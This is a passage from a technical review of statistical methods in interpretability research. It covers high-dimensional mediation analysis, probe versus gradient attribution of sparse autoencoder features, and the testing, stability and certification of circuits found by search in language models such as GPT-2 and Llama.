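The residuals Y − Zβ̂ still contain the part of each effect that the penalty removed, and the correction adds it back. The matrix Ω is an approximate inverse of Σ̂ = ZᵀZ/n. With fewer predictors than samples, Ω can be the exact inverse, and the formula gives ordinary least squares. With more predictors than samples no inverse exists, and substituting Y = Zβ + ε shows what is left over:

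√n(β̂ᵈ − β) = (1/√n) Ω Zᵀε + √n(ΩΣ̂ − I)(β − β̂).

The first term on the right is approximately normal in large samples and is used to compute the p-value. The second is leftover bias, which must be negligible. Under standard conditions, the entries of ΩΣ̂ − I are of order √(log p/n), and the lasso's errors add up to order s√(log p/n), where s is the number of non-zero coefficients. The leftover bias is then of order s log p/√n, so the method needs s to be much smaller than √n/log p. Many versions also require a sparse inverse covariance matrix.

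This condition is strict. With 400 samples and 6,000 mediators, √n/log p is about 2.3. With a million prompts and 32,000 sparse autoencoder features, it is about 96, so the condition requires that far fewer than 96 features affect the output. These figures are only orders of magnitude because they leave out constants, but Osarfo and colleagues note that leftover bias often distorts the debiased lasso in practice.

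### When screening on the same data does harm

Suppose a researcher with 400 samples screens 6,000 mediators by the size of their estimated αⱼ and keeps the top 67. Even if every true αⱼ is zero, the 67 mediators will have p-values for αⱼ of about 0.011 or less. All 67 are significant at the 5% level, so the joint test depends only on the p-values for βⱼ.

Screening mediators by αⱼ leaves the p-values for βⱼ valid as long as the shortlist includes every mediator that affects the outcome. In the linear model, given the exposure and the mediators, the estimate of βⱼ is random only through ε. The screening uses the exposure and the mediators but not the outcome, so it doesn't change the distribution of ε. If the screening drops such a mediator, the regression attributes some of its effect to correlated mediators on the list.

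The expected number of false positives also depends on how many tests the researcher corrects for. A Bonferroni correction for 67 candidates sets the threshold at 0.00075. Suppose that none of the 6,000 mediators responds to the exposure. If only five affect the outcome, the expected number of false positives is about 0.007. If all 6,000 do, it is about 4.5, because about that many p-values for αⱼ fall below the threshold by chance and the test of the other path no longer excludes them. Correcting for all 6,000 lowers the expected number to 0.05.

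Screening mediators by their association with the outcome causes the same problem for βⱼ. The problem is worst when the exposure affects most mediators, as a change of prompt usually does in a network. A researcher who shortlists features by their correlation with the output should therefore correct for the whole dictionary or run the second stage on new prompts.

### Three responses to correlated or weak mediators

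CHIMA replaces both stages that work poorly when mediators are correlated. For screening, it uses Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Y, the coefficients with the smallest Euclidean norm that fit the data exactly, with a small ridge term added for stability. This accounts for all the mediators together, so it can retain one like M₂ in the example above. CHIMA then ranks the mediators by the product of each one's coefficient and its estimated αⱼ.

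To test βⱼ, CHIMA estimates it by vᵀY/(vᵀMⱼ), where v is a vector chosen to be nearly orthogonal to every predictor except Mⱼ. Any overlap between v and the other predictors biases the estimate, but forcing v too close to orthogonality makes the estimate noisy. CHIMA therefore chooses v by minimising the sum of a bias term and a noise term, and this minimisation has a closed-form solution.

Osarfo and colleagues simulated 400 samples with 6,000 or 8,000 mediators, of which four or six were real. They used several correlation patterns, including one in which every pair of mediator errors had a correlation of 0.85. They report that CHIMA found real mediators even under strong correlation and outperformed three earlier methods, although those methods kept shortlists twice as long. In the equal-correlation pattern, the smallest non-zero αⱼ was at least seven standard errors from zero, so exposure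 effects were easy to find. The smallest βⱼ was only about 2.5 standard errors from zero, even if the real mediators were known in advance. The simulations are therefore a serious test of whether CHIMA can separate correlated mediators, but they don't cover cases with many weak ones.

Shi and colleagues assume that mediators are correlated because a few hidden factors influence many of them. They regress each mediator on the exposure, use principal component analysis to find the main shared patterns in the residuals, and subtract them. They then apply the debiased lasso to what is left, with the shared patterns as extra predictors, and use the joint test with false discovery control. In their simulations, this method controlled the false discovery rate across a wide range of correlation structures and had power competitive with existing methods.

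If a shared factor accounts for 85% of every mediator's variance, the regression can use only the remaining 15% to separate the mediators' effects. This makes standard errors about 2.6 times as large as they would be for uncorrelated mediators with the same variance.

Both methods assume that few mediators matter. *Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Mediation Models* (Lahiry, Mukherjee and Sur, 2026) drops that assumption. It lets the number of mediators grow in proportion to the number of samples and allows every mediator to have a small effect. The estimator fits the exposure-to-mediator paths on one half of the data and the mediator-to-outcome paths on the other half, using a bias-corrected form of ridge regression. The two halves then swap roles (cross-fitting), and averaging the two results halves the variance in large samples. Lahiry et al. prove that the estimates of the total indirect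 effect and of each product αⱼβⱼ are approximately normal, and show how to estimate their variances.

This third setting looks most like a language model, where many components may each contribute a little. The guarantees for this setting still depend on the equations being linear, and allowing for many weak effects doesn't help the researcher detect any one of them.

### What carries over to networks

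No published study seems to have used the debiased lasso or any of these mediation methods on the components of a neural network, probably because patching makes them unnecessary. When a researcher uses regression instead, perhaps because she has only saved activations to work with, several of its assumptions fail.

The first problem is that components affect one another. Suppose a change of prompt raises the activation of head A by 1, A raises the activation of a later head B by 1, and B raises the output by 1. Patching A changes the output by 1, because the change passes through B. In the regression, however, βⱼ is the effect of a component with all the others held fixed, which is 0 for A because A affects the output only through B. Even a perfectly executed mediation analysis would therefore give A an indirect effect of 0. The two methods measure different effects, and anyone who plans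 to ablate A wants the one measured by patching.

Activations are deterministic functions of the prompt, whereas each gene in a genetic study varies partly at random, which helps the regression separate the genes' effects. If component B copies component A, their activations are identical on every prompt, and the regression fits equally well with coefficients of 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or one half each. No amount of data can separate the two components' effects, but patching A and B separately would.

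Exact copies are an extreme case, but near-copies are common. The variance inflation factor is the amount by which a feature's correlation with other directions in the activation multiplies the variance of its estimated coefficient. Guo and colleagues estimated this factor for features they had selected from sparse autoencoders in four language models. The medians ranged from 78 to 142, and the method tends to underestimate it. At those values, the rest of the activation predicts about 99% of the variation in a feature's score, and a regression needs 78 to 142 times as many prompts for the same precision as it would with uncorrelated features. In the equal-correlation simulations of Osarfo and colleagues, the factor was about 7.

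Background differences between prompts also cause confounding. An easier sentence can raise both a head's activation and the logit difference, even if the head doesn't affect the logit difference. Patching compares two runs on the same prompt, so these differences cancel, but a regression has to adjust for them. Regression also assumes that a component has the same effect on every prompt, regardless of the other components' activations. The large gap between the denoising and noising effects of head 9 in layer 9 shows that this assumption can be badly wrong.

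The closest work to a direct application uses sparse autoencoder features to describe texts, not to explain a network. Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, study cases where a text's topic affects both the treatment and the outcome. They use the lasso on one part of the data to choose features that predict the treatment, then check on another part whether the remaining features add anything. In one simulation with a true effect of 2, adjusting for all the features by double machine learning, which combines models of treatment and outcome, reduced the bias from 0.153 to 0.048. The confidence intervals still never contained the true effect, because with thousands of texts they were so narrow that a bias of about 2% was enough to exclude it.

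### Why association need not predict intervention

The coefficient βⱼ is a slope fitted to naturally occurring activations. Interpretability researchers use similar slopes, called linear probes, to find features. Guo and colleagues asked whether such evidence is enough to determine the effect of intervening on the feature.

Let H be the network's activations on a prompt, F(H) the log-probability of the right answer, and Δ(H) the edit that an intervention makes to the activations. Their estimand, the intervention attribution, is

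E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)].

The gradient ∇F gives how fast the output changes as each activation changes, so the attribution is the average effect the edit would have if the network responded linearly. One backward pass per prompt is enough to compute the gradient. The probe's prediction is the fitted slope times the average change the edit makes to the feature's score.

Their first result is that observational data generally don't identify the attribution. Suppose all observed activations lie on a horizontal line in a plane, and the intervention pushes them upwards. If a function F matches the observed outputs, so does F plus five times the height above the line. Switching to the second function leaves every correlation, rank test and probe coefficient the same, but increases the effect of moving up by one unit by 5. Replacing 5 with another number can produce any effect, positive or negative. The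 same construction works in any number of dimensions if the average edit has a part outside the directions in which the observed activations vary.

That condition held almost completely in their data. They compared prompts only within groups with the same task, answer and length. No group had more than 11 prompts, so the activations within a group could vary in at most ten directions out of thousands. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's output direction to the activations, and in the median case over 99.9% of that edit's length lay outside the directions in which the activations varied. With unlimited prompts whose activations varied in every direction, this argument would no longer apply, and the data could in principle reveal the gradient, although a single correlation or probe coefficient still wouldn't.

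Their second result splits the probe's error into three terms:

prediction − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance.

The Stein residual appears when the output is curved, because a slope fitted across prompts differs from the average local slope. The omitted-variable term appears when the feature's score varies with something the intervention does not change. The covariance appears when the edit is larger on prompts where the network is more sensitive, which can happen with ablation. Guo and colleagues give an example of each.

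| Activation | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution | Non-zero term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally likely | x³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | Stein residual: −2 |
| Two equal coordinates | second coordinate | add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | Omitted variable: 1 |
| 0 or 2, equally likely | x²/4 | set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | Covariance: −0.5 |

In the last row, setting the activation to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and changes nothing on the rest, so the true effect is −0.5. The probe gives exactly this value, but the gradient is wrong by a factor of two. An attribution is only as accurate as its straight-line approximation, which has to be checked against real interventions.

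### Probes and gradients on four language models

Guo and colleagues ran that check on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one sparse autoencoder per model. Their 11 tasks included country capitals, indirect object identification and simple addition. They measured effects in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability within each task.

For features that a statistical importance test had selected, the median attribution under steering was 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe coefficient. Noise in the coefficients could also produce small ratios, so data were simulated in which the true coefficient equalled the attribution. For every model, all 20,000 simulated medians were larger than the observed one. The evidence is weaker for individual features, where the gap was significant in 227 of 756 cases.

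Adding more predictors didn't make the probe stable. When the same feature's score at other text positions was added, the coefficient changed sign in 108 of 361 cases. The attribution can't change in this way because it doesn't depend on which predictors are in the regression.

In the main ablation test, they removed one feature at a time on held-out prompts and compared the actual change with both predictions.

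| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a disagreement, so the probe's sign agreement of 17% to 35% doesn't mean that it usually predicted the wrong sign. The probe predicted zero whenever the feature was inactive at the last position in the prompt, the only position it read. Many features are active only at earlier positions, where ablation still removes them.

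Probes that average a feature over all positions mostly avoid this problem. Their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average. So a better probe would narrow the gap in the table considerably, but on the Gemma models its sign would still match the attribution's only about half the time.

The steering results depend heavily on step size. For tiny steps, which changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1% in the median case, the attribution was closer to the actual response per unit than the probe coefficient was for all 380 features tested. This is mostly expected, since a gradient describes the response to tiny steps. With a step as large as the feature's highest observed activation, the attribution was still closer for at least 97% of the features from the importance test. At five times that size,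 the actual response per unit differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size for 65% to 74% of these features.

Guo and colleagues also used simulations to check the coverage of their confidence intervals. With activations resembling those of a sparse autoencoder, nominal 95% intervals for the attribution of an ablation contained the true value about 94% of the time, but coverage for the Stein residual was only 82% to 84%. In a simulation with three to five prompts per group, intervals based on plug-in estimates had coverage of 35% to 56%, because averaging over 60 groups narrowed the intervals without removing the bias within each group. Unbiased estimates raised coverage to about 96%.

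To compare ways of choosing features, the researchers selected sets of up to ten by several criteria and ablated each set on prompts they hadn't used to compute the attributions. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations of model and task. This is a fair test, although they designed it after seeing their main results. Attribution also did better than the statistical importance test in 23 of the 28 combinations, but the 95% interval for the average difference ran from −0.18 to 1.44 when they allowed for variation between tasks. Some observational methods may therefore produce useful shortlists, even though their scores can't be used to determine the size or sign of an intervention's effect.

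## Testing a whole circuit found by search

A circuit search chooses among sets of components or edges. In a commonly used graph of GPT-2 small, an edge carries the output of one attention head or MLP (the block of neurons in each layer) to a later head or MLP, or to the final output. The graph has 32,491 edges, and about 10⁷⁸⁹ circuits contain exactly 1% of them. Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit on its own reproduces the full network's behaviour. If faithfulness is scored between 0 and 1, the union bound requires about 4.5 million prompts to estimate the score of every set of edges to within 0.05, compared with 20,700 for every set of heads.

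Selection errors also add up within a circuit. Suppose 200 edges have no effect, their estimated contributions have independent errors with standard deviation σ, and a circuit's score is the sum of its edges' contributions. A search that keeps every edge with a positive estimate will keep about 100, each overestimated by 0.8σ on average, so the circuit's measured score will be about 80σ too high. If the 100 edges had been chosen in advance, the score's standard error would be only 10σ. Real scores aren't sums, but a circuit's score on its discovery prompts can be much more inflated than a single head's.

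### Where the prompts enter a search

ACDC, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches by greedy edge pruning. It starts with the full network and goes through the edges one at a time. For each edge, it replaces the signal with the one from a corrupted prompt and measures the average change in output over the discovery prompts. If the change is below a threshold, it removes the edge permanently and tests the next edge in the remaining network.

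The prompts therefore affect every decision, and each decision affects the later ones. Suppose heads A and B do the same job. Removing A changes little while B remains, but removing B after A changes a lot, so the search keeps B. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that small differences in the input can change such choices.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), the gradient-based approximation to patching, scores all the edges at once. For a clean prompt x and a corrupted prompt x′, the score of edge e is

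Sₑ = (Mₑ(x′) − Mₑ(x)) · ∇ₑg(x),

where Mₑ is the signal on the edge and ∇ₑg(x) is the gradient of the output score g with respect to that signal. Like any linear approximation, this can fail badly. Suppose the output equals the signal up to a maximum of 1, and the signal is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0. A variant called EAP-IG (IG for integrated gradients) averages the gradient over steps between the two prompts. Here the average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of −2 gives the right answer.

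Both versions average each edge's scores over the discovery prompts and keep the top edges. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, researchers usually keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%, on the held-out prompts. This rule uses the held-out prompts to choose the circuit, so an unbiased estimate of the circuit's faithfulness needs a third set of prompts.

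### Formal tests of published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) appears to present the first formal set of statistical tests for whole circuits. It includes separate strict tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is located only in that circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything superfluous.

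- **Equivalence.** If the circuit performs like the full model, each should outscore the other on about half the prompts. The null hypothesis is that the circuit's share of wins is within 0.1 of one half. The statistic is the observed share's distance from one half, and a binomial distribution gives the p-value.
- **Independence.** If only the circuit does the task, then knocking it out should leave a network whose score on a prompt is unrelated to the full model's score. The null hypothesis is that the two scores are independent. The statistic is a general measure of dependence called HSIC, and the researchers shuffled one set of scores to get its null distribution.
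- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing a superfluous one. To find out what a superfluous edge does, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing one of the new edges. For each real edge, the null hypothesis is that its removal has a larger effect than over 90% of these removals. They used a binomial test with a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges.

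In all three tests the null hypothesis is that the circuit has the desirable property, so a circuit passes if the test does not reject it. The caption of the paper's results table reverses this. The researchers tested two synthetic circuits, which they knew to be correct because a compiler had built them into the network, and four circuits from earlier studies. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, the greater-than circuit completes a year with a later one, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a description of a Python function.

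| Circuit | Share of prompts on which it outscores the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | always tied | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 3% | fail | pass (p = 0.67) | pass |
| IOI | 24% | fail | fail (p = 0.01) | fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | fail | fail (p < 0.001) | fail |
| Docstring | 10% | fail | fail (p = 0.01) | unclear |

The paper contradicts itself about whether the docstring circuit is minimal. The main text says it is, but an appendix says that fewer than half of the circuit's edges could be distinguished from superfluous ones and that only the induction and synthetic circuits passed the minimality test.

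When a circuit passes a test because the null hypothesis wasn't rejected, the result is weak evidence if there are few prompts. In the equivalence test, a circuit that outscored the model on only 4 of 20 prompts would still pass, with p = 0.051. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests miss a real difference. Low power may be part of the reason the induction circuit passed the independence test, which used 40 text sequences. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that is slightly worse than the model on every prompt fails, while one that is much better on half the prompts and much worse on the rest passes.

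The failures on minimality are useful for pruning circuits. The researchers could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, and about 20% of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

### What beating random circuits establishes

Shi and colleagues also designed two easier tests. The sufficiency test compares a circuit's faithfulness with that of 100 random circuits, built from random paths through the network. The null hypothesis is that the circuit beats fewer than 90% of random circuits, so to pass at the 5% level it has to beat at least 96 of the 100. The partial necessity test checks in the same way whether knocking out the circuit does more damage than knocking out a random one.

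All four published circuits did well on sufficiency. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30% of the network's edges, and the IOI and greater-than circuits beat random circuits containing 90%.

Beating random circuits of the same size is an easy test for a circuit found by search, just as beating random heads is for selected heads. Even random circuits that keep 90% of the model's edges are easier to beat than one might expect. If a task needs 100 particular edges, a random 90% of all edges includes every one of them only about once in 38,000 draws (0.9¹⁰⁰), so nearly all the random circuits lack an edge the task needs. Passing therefore shows that the circuit is better than a random one, but another circuit of the same size could be just as faithful or more so. Testing for that would require comparing the circuit with others also found by search, as in the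 permutation tests that repeat the whole selection.

The p-value also accounts only for the random choice of circuits. The prompts stay fixed, so it doesn't measure whether the result would hold on new ones. Shi and colleagues took their data from the original studies and don't describe separating discovery prompts from test prompts. The induction circuit, which did best overall, and its 40 sequences both came from Conmy's group, so the circuit may have been tested on the same data used to find it. Any such overlap would make passing more likely, so the failures on equivalence are more convincing than the passes on sufficiency.

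Knocking out each of the four circuits did more damage than knocking out random circuits from the rest of the network. For the docstring circuit, this was no longer true when the random circuits were drawn from the whole network. For the IOI and greater-than circuits, patching the entire network with corrupted activations did less damage than patching the circuit alone. Vaidvanathan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ablated all 144 heads. A large knockout effect is therefore poor evidence that a circuit contains everything needed for the task.

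### How much circuits change between searches

Testing one circuit doesn't show whether a second search would have found the same one. To find out, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG many times on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using the IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement tasks. Depending on the comparison, they drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, used new data sets of the same kind, or paraphrased the prompts.

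The Jaccard index used here measures the overlap between two circuits. It is the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.43 share 60% of their edges. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

The paper reports average overlaps of 0.56 for bootstrap samples, 0.79 for new data and 0.80 for paraphrases. The paraphrase average leaves out subject-verb agreement because the researchers didn't paraphrase that task. The table gives averages over the five combinations of model and task that all three comparisons share.

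| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample of the prompts | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New data set of the same kind | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that individual edges vary with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust. Sampling noise alone makes the difference between the first two rows hard to explain. Two bootstrap samples of one data set should differ about as much as two fresh data sets of the same size, so the overlaps should be similar. The data sets may have differed in size or content. A difference in content would also help explain why one Llama model's error on the IOI task fell from 0.66 with bootstrap samples to 0.15 with new data.

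The search settings mattered even more. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one configuration produced a circuit of 28 edges and another a circuit of 10, with errors of 0.19 and 0.20, and the two circuits shared only three edges. On the IOI task, a nine-edge circuit shared only one edge with the most typical circuit, which had six. But nearly every configuration's IOI circuit in that model disagreed with the full model on about 70% of prompts, so the IOI result is better evidence about failed searches than about how stable a good circuit would be.

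Some edges recur across searches. In 330 searches for the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small, with all the settings varying, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and seven appeared in over 80% of circuits. One of those seven runs from head 9 in layer 9, a Name Mover in the IOI circuit, to the output.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap of at least 0.8 across 100 or more bootstrap samples before calling a circuit stable. Of the eight combinations of model and task with published figures, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small reached that threshold. But the measure treats all edges alike, so a circuit with a stable core and many interchangeable minor edges would also fail.

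### Noise, equivalent circuits or mixed mechanisms

A network may be doing the same thing even when two searches return different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a task in which the model has to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, varying only how common the tokens were in the model's training data. They ran three ACDC searches for each combination of five Pythia models and five token sets (four frequency bands and a mixed control), which produced 75 circuits.

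The circuits for rare tokens were larger, but the circuits were less specialised than they looked. Edges found only for one band also helped on the others, and in every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most bands kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within a single band returned different circuits that did the same job. The researchers conclude that greedy pruning picks one of many equivalent circuits.

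That is a negative result, so its value depends on whether the tests could have detected a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow either of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for the two rules. The same analysis detected the difference in all six. On the copying task, the analysis had an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own band only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It also couldn't have detected specialisation within a component, such as between features of the same MLP.

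A circuit's score also depends on which edges the study keeps when running it. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the search selected at least one of them. On the copying task, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges. A high score from this method therefore describes a much larger circuit than the one the search returned.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports the opposite problem, in which one faithful circuit contains two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on addition problems scored 0.92 for faithfulness on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, where the model has to recall which object is in which box. A circuit found on entity binding scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. The researchers then searched an equal mixture of the two tasks and found a single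 circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the entity-binding circuit and 28% from both. A researcher could not tell from this circuit's faithfulness scores that it contained two mechanisms.

This may happen within a single task too. The test of IOI circuits on altered sentences, described earlier, was part of a comparison of 32 variants of four tasks. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and seven in neither. Overlap was a poor guide to transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for those that transferred one way, though it was lower, at 0.45, for pairs that didn't transfer.

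The researchers counted a failure only if the drop in faithfulness exceeded the noise from sampling test prompts. They ran one search per variant, so this margin doesn't include noise from the search. Some of the smaller failures may therefore be due to chance, but the largest are too big for that. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

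A researcher who finds different circuits in two conditions should test each circuit on the other condition's prompts. She should also repeat the search within each condition to see how much circuits vary by chance. If both circuits work in both conditions, she has little reason to claim two mechanisms, even if the circuits share few edges.

### Certifying stability by subsampling

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical guarantee of stability that works with any search method. The procedure deletes each discovery example with probability p, runs the search on the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies an edge as part of the circuit if the edge's probability of appearing in the resulting circuit is above a threshold τ, and as outside the circuit if its probability of being absent is above τ. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the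 edge out. A binomial test with a Bonferroni correction accounts for the error in estimating these probabilities from a finite number of runs.

The guarantee covers changes to the data set. Suppose someone removes, adds or replaces r examples. With probability pʳ, the random deletions remove every changed example, and the search then sees the same data as before. The changes can therefore shift an edge's probability of appearing by at most 1 − pʳ. If this probability was above τ, it stays above one half whenever τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half, which gives

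r ≤ log(1.5 − τ)/log p.

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the guarantee covers one change. With p = 0.99 it covers 59.

The theorem states that the certified decision can't change, but the proof shows this only for the majority vote. With p = 0.6, one changed example could lower an edge's probability from 0.96 to 0.56. The edge would still win the vote, but a new run of the procedure would abstain and drop it from the certified circuit.

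On language tasks in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits and ordinary EAP-IG circuits both reached 100% accuracy on held-out prompts, but the certified circuits had 58% fewer edges on IOI and 75% fewer on greater-than. On a harder version of IOI with distracting clauses, the certified circuits reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for the ordinary ones. The difference is six prompts out of 100, and Anani and colleagues chose p, τ and the circuit size by accuracy on the same prompts, so the gain could easily be due to selection.

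The largest guarantees also come from searches that use very little data. With 100 discovery prompts and p = 0.99, each search gets one prompt on average, and 37% of searches get none. If a search with no prompts returned an empty circuit, no edge could appear in more than 63% of runs, and the procedure would certify nothing at the study's thresholds, which were all 85% or higher. The certified circuits must therefore depend partly on how the code handles searches with no prompts.

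The gains appear much larger in image models, but Anani and colleagues tested each class's circuit only on images of that class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100% on crocodiles. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that fool standard classifiers, the full network was right 7% of the time, ordinary circuits 60% and certified circuits 94%. A circuit that is right 94% of the time when the network is right 7% of the time must disagree with the network on at least 87% of the images. Even if such a circuit detects its class well, it is a poor account of what the network does with those images.

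A stable circuit can be wrong for other reasons. If every discovery prompt shares an irrelevant cue, so does every subsample, and the procedure will certify the edges that respond to the cue. An error in the intervention code, like the one Huang found, would also recur in every run. Abstention can also remove edges that matter. If two edges do the same job and the search keeps one in about half the runs and the other in the rest, the certified circuit will contain neither.

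### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

All of these methods maximise or test faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether faithfulness identifies the better of two circuits. They ran four search methods on IOI, greater-than, docstring completion and an acronym task, 30 times each, with 100 discovery prompts per run. They made all the circuits for each task the same size because larger circuits tend to do better.

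They then scored every circuit on a validation set and a test set, each with 100 new prompts. On the validation set, they measured faithfulness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's. On the test set, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model or, for the greater-than task, a correct answer. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score did worse on the test set.

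| Search method | Pairs misranked | Average loss on the test set in misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP (learns which edges to keep) | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

The design uses separate prompts for discovery, validation and testing, so prompt reuse can't explain the reversals. The losses are small, however. With 100 test prompts, one percentage point is one prompt. Two equally good circuits will usually still differ slightly in test score by chance, and ranking them by faithfulness will put the lower-scoring one first about half the time. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference for these pairs, so near-ties probably account for many of the misrankings. The 435 pairs also aren't independent, because they are drawn from the same 30 circuits.

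Both measures also come from running the circuit with activations from other prompts in place of the missing edges. The table therefore compares two versions of faithfulness, one based on probabilities and the other on answers. Some disagreement between them is normal, so the table supports the modest conclusion that a slightly better KL score is weak evidence of a better circuit.

Errors were larger when the validation score used a different kind of ablation from the test. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made candidate circuits by swapping edges in and out of published ones. On the greater-than task, the KL score misranked 4.4% of pairs when validation and test both used activations from other prompts. When validation used zero ablation instead, the score misranked 53.4% of pairs, no better than chance, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

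Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replaced signals, which give the remaining components unusual inputs. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the signals the circuits would have received in the intact network. For 96 pairs, at least one choice of signals corrected the ranking on both sets. They tried up to 50 random choices per pair, which gave each ranking many chances to flip, so this figure needs to be compared with how often the same procedure would overturn a correct ranking. The smallest restorations are stronger evidence, because they returned about 5% of the eligible groups of signals and still corrected 60 of the 100 pairs.

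## What a valid confidence interval does not establish

Suppose a researcher picks head 9 in layer 9 using discovery prompts, tests it on new ones, and gets an unbiased estimate with a valid interval. The interval is only for the average change in a particular score when a particular activation replaces the head's own, over a particular population of prompts. She will usually want to claim more, for example that this head matters most, that the model does the task there, or that the head carries a certain piece of information. Correcting for selection doesn't help establish any of these claims, and it couldn't have caught the misplaced ablation that Huang found.

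### Interactions with the rest of the network

The claim that a head matters most already runs into trouble, because denoising and noising can give different answers. For a clean prompt x, a corrupted prompt x′ and a component M, the two effects are:

- Denoising effect: D = g(x′, M(x)) − g(x′)
- Noising effect: N = g(x) − g(x, M(x′))

The rest of the network processes the corrupted prompt in D and the clean prompt in N. Subtracting one from the other gives

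I = N − D = g(x) − g(x, M(x′)) − g(x′, M(x)) + g(x′),

so N = D + I. The term I is the interaction, the amount by which the component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. Vaidvanathan and colleagues, who derive this result, call N the natural indirect effect and D the pure indirect effect.

The interaction exists because every component of a transformer has a bypass. Components add their outputs to a running sum, the residual stream, which later layers read. A change of prompt therefore reaches the later layers both through the component and around it. If the later layers responded linearly, the two contributions would simply add up and I would be zero. But if the score were the product of the two, and each went from 0 to 1, then D would be 0 and N would be 1. In general,

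I = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where δ_M is the change in the component's output, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, averaged over the region between the four runs. Interactions therefore tend to be small when the clean and corrupted prompts are nearly alike.

### An example with a backup head

Suppose two heads can supply the right name. On a clean prompt, head A adds 2 to the logit difference. Head B, in a later layer, adds nothing if A has written the name and 1.5 if A hasn't. On a corrupted prompt, neither head has the right name to copy.

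| Prompt | Activation given to A | A adds | B adds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Denoising A raises the score from 0 to 2, and noising A lowers it from 2 to 1.5. So D is 2, N is 0.5 and the interaction is −1.5. If every prompt gives these scores, neither estimate has any sampling error, and adding prompts won't shrink the difference between D and N.

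Head B is harder to find. It adds nothing in the ordinary clean or corrupted run, so swapping its activation between them has exactly zero effect in either direction. Noising A alone lowers the score by 0.5 and noising B alone lowers it by 0, but noising both lowers it by 2. The remaining 1.5 is a cross-interaction, which appears only when the researcher alters both heads.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the noising effect of any set of components is the sum of the individual effects plus one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million such subsets, so single-head effects can't in general predict the noising effect of the whole set.

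### How the IOI rankings change

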